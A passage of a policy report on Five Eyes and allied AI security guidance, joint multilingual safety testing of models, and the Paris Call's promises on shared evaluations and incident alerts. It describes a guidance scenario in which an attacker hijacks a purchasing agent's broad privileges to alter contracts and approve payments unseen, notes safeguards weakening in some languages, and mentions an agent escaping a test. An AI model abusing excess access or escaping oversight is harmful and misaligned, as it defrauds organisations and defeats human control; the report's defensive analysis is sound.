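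The signatures probably also carry weight with boards, since the agencies wrote for directors and called cyber risk a leadership responsibility. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, soon summarised the message for organisations, and Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, turned it into legal and compliance steps. As with the national assessments, no published figures show whether boards acted on it. The message may also have missed the companies that needed it most, since many small and medium-sized businesses that haven't invested in security have no lawyer to read Five Eyes statements for them. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told CNN that these businesses would be "sitting ducks", while large corporations already invest in security.

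Allied signatures also help protect a government from the suspicion that it is promoting its own industry. American companies make most of the leading AI models, so if CISA and the NSA alone had told organizations around the world to use AI in their security operations, the advice could have looked like a sales pitch. The British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies have less reason to advertise American products. The protection is only partial. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, a story in The American Conservative, put the commercial advice in the headline. Basford Canales, in the Guardian's report, *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, noted that Australia had signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic in March.

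### Technical guidance

Engineers get far more from the joint guidance that the same agencies have published since 2023. The table compares the main documents on AI.

| Subject and date | Countries whose agencies signed | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development, November 2023 | 18, including Chile, Nigeria and Singapore | Security tasks for each stage of an AI system's life, from design to maintenance |
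| Deployment, April 2024 | The Five Eyes | How to run a model that someone else built, for example by keeping its files in isolated storage |
| Data security, May 2025 | The Five Eyes except Canada | How to check where training data came from and detect tampering |
| Industrial systems, December 2025 | The Five Eyes, Germany and the Netherlands | Limits on AI in plants and utilities, where people should stay responsible for safety decisions |
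| Agents, May 2026 | The Five Eyes | How to restrict AI systems that act on their own |

The newest of these, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), comes from the same six agencies as the June statement. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents. The 30-page guidance divides the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected systems, and unclear accountability.

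In one of its invented scenarios, a company uses an agent to approve purchases and, to save time, gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and nobody notices because the logs record these actions as a trusted agent's normal work.

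The agencies' remedies are specific enough to turn into settings. They say a company should give an agent only the access its task requires, issue temporary credentials for sensitive actions, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An engineer could check a purchasing agent against that list in an afternoon. One request in the June statement, to "stay actively engaged as threats and guidance evolve", is too vague to check this way.

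It is also hard to follow both documents at once. In May the agencies told organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to assume that the agents may behave unexpectedly. Seven weeks later they told leaders to put AI into security operations because their adversaries were moving faster. Watching a hospital's network for intruders is risky and sensitive work. A hospital could follow both by letting AI look for weaknesses and unusual behaviour while people approve any changes, but the June statement doesn't explain this or refer to the May guidance.

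The agencies acknowledge gaps in their knowledge of attacks on agents. They say industry reports focus on misuse of AI platforms rather than on threats unique to agents, and that existing tests may miss critical problems. They therefore ask security specialists to work with AI developers and governments on threat information, and to share the findings of their evaluations. CISA and the NSA signed that request about a month before the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its own evaluation findings. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since testers can share findings privately, but most of the people who deploy agents would not see them.

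No agency seems to have measured how many organisations follow any of the five documents. The 2023 guidelines have influenced other rule-writers. Britain based a voluntary code of practice on them, and that code became the basis of a European technical standard. This doesn't show whether companies follow the guidelines. A government could start measuring use in its own departments by counting how many of their AI agents can change sensitive records without a person's approval.

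### Testing models together

Allied governments also run joint tests of AI models. Ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, launched a network of government AI institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In one exercise, members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI graders compared with human graders. A single institute would struggle to find this out because the work requires people who can judge whether an answer in Telugu would help a criminal. A Kenyan bank, for example, has an interest in whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Swahili.

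Another exercise, in 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The testers were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. Shared methods make later results comparable, but they aren't warnings about a particular model. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI was such a warning, and it involved only two countries.

### The Paris Call

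In November 2026 a wider group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share both test results and warnings. The call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France held in Paris and online on 9 November, with about 50 participants. The seven companies that took part signed it, as did several governments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, whose department runs Gold Eagle, attended. But the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

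The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warnings and reporting of serious incidents, including hacking and loss of control over an AI system. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron as saying that everyone had committed to share alerts better after a serious incident.

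A shared format would be useful because a company that wants to compare two models' resistance to prompt injection now has to read reports from institutes that use different tests. The value of the repository will depend on who decides what is sensitive. If each government or developer decides for itself, any of them could leave out every hacking score and still keep its promise.

The promise of alerts is weaker, because the signatories will only study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. A French official who learned that an agent had escaped from a test would still have to work out whom to contact in the Canadian government. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions. The EU's reporting law, by comparison, sets both a deadline and a recipient.

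The United States and China did not sign the call, which also limits it because most frontier models come from those two countries. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so other governments could get some warnings about American models directly from the companies. No comparable route exists for Chinese models, although anyone can test the ones that are free to download.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* adds that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. In September he had asked only that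 the countries with the most advanced AI establish contact and exchange information, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The September request seems more achievable, since rivals can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so the work will fall to his successor.

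### Countries outside the alliances

Most governments belong to neither the Five Eyes nor the AI institutes' network. They can read what the agencies publish, and some pass it on, as Thailand's response team did with Britain's warning about a wave of patches. In the hypothetical water-company case, allied agencies received the hackers' internet addresses while the flaw was still secret. A utility in Ghana with the same device would have had to wait for CISA's public notice, perhaps twelve days later, and then secure the device before attackers who had read the same notice could exploit it.

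Countries that share security guidance can still be denied access to the models themselves. The Fable 5 ban excluded Britons and Canadians along with everyone else, and SecurityWeek reports that Macron strongly urged the United States at the G7 summit in June not to keep advanced AI to itself. France has its own AI companies and a capable cyber agency to help it find out what a new model can do. Sierra Leone, whose leader also took part in the Paris meeting, has far fewer ways to find out.

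In July France and the Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit organisation, hosted a discussion of this problem at the UN. The United Nations' announcement, *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, described expertise in AI and security as "unevenly developed across the world", and the organisers wanted countries to share the benefits of AI in defence more fairly. Translation and training would help, and so would more detailed public warnings. A British bank that finds the June statement too vague can ask the NCSC, which draws on intelligence for its advice. A small country's response team may have only the statement's three pages, so it loses most when the authors leave out evidence they could have published. The Paris Call's repository could give such a team test results to work from, if the signatories include any on hacking.
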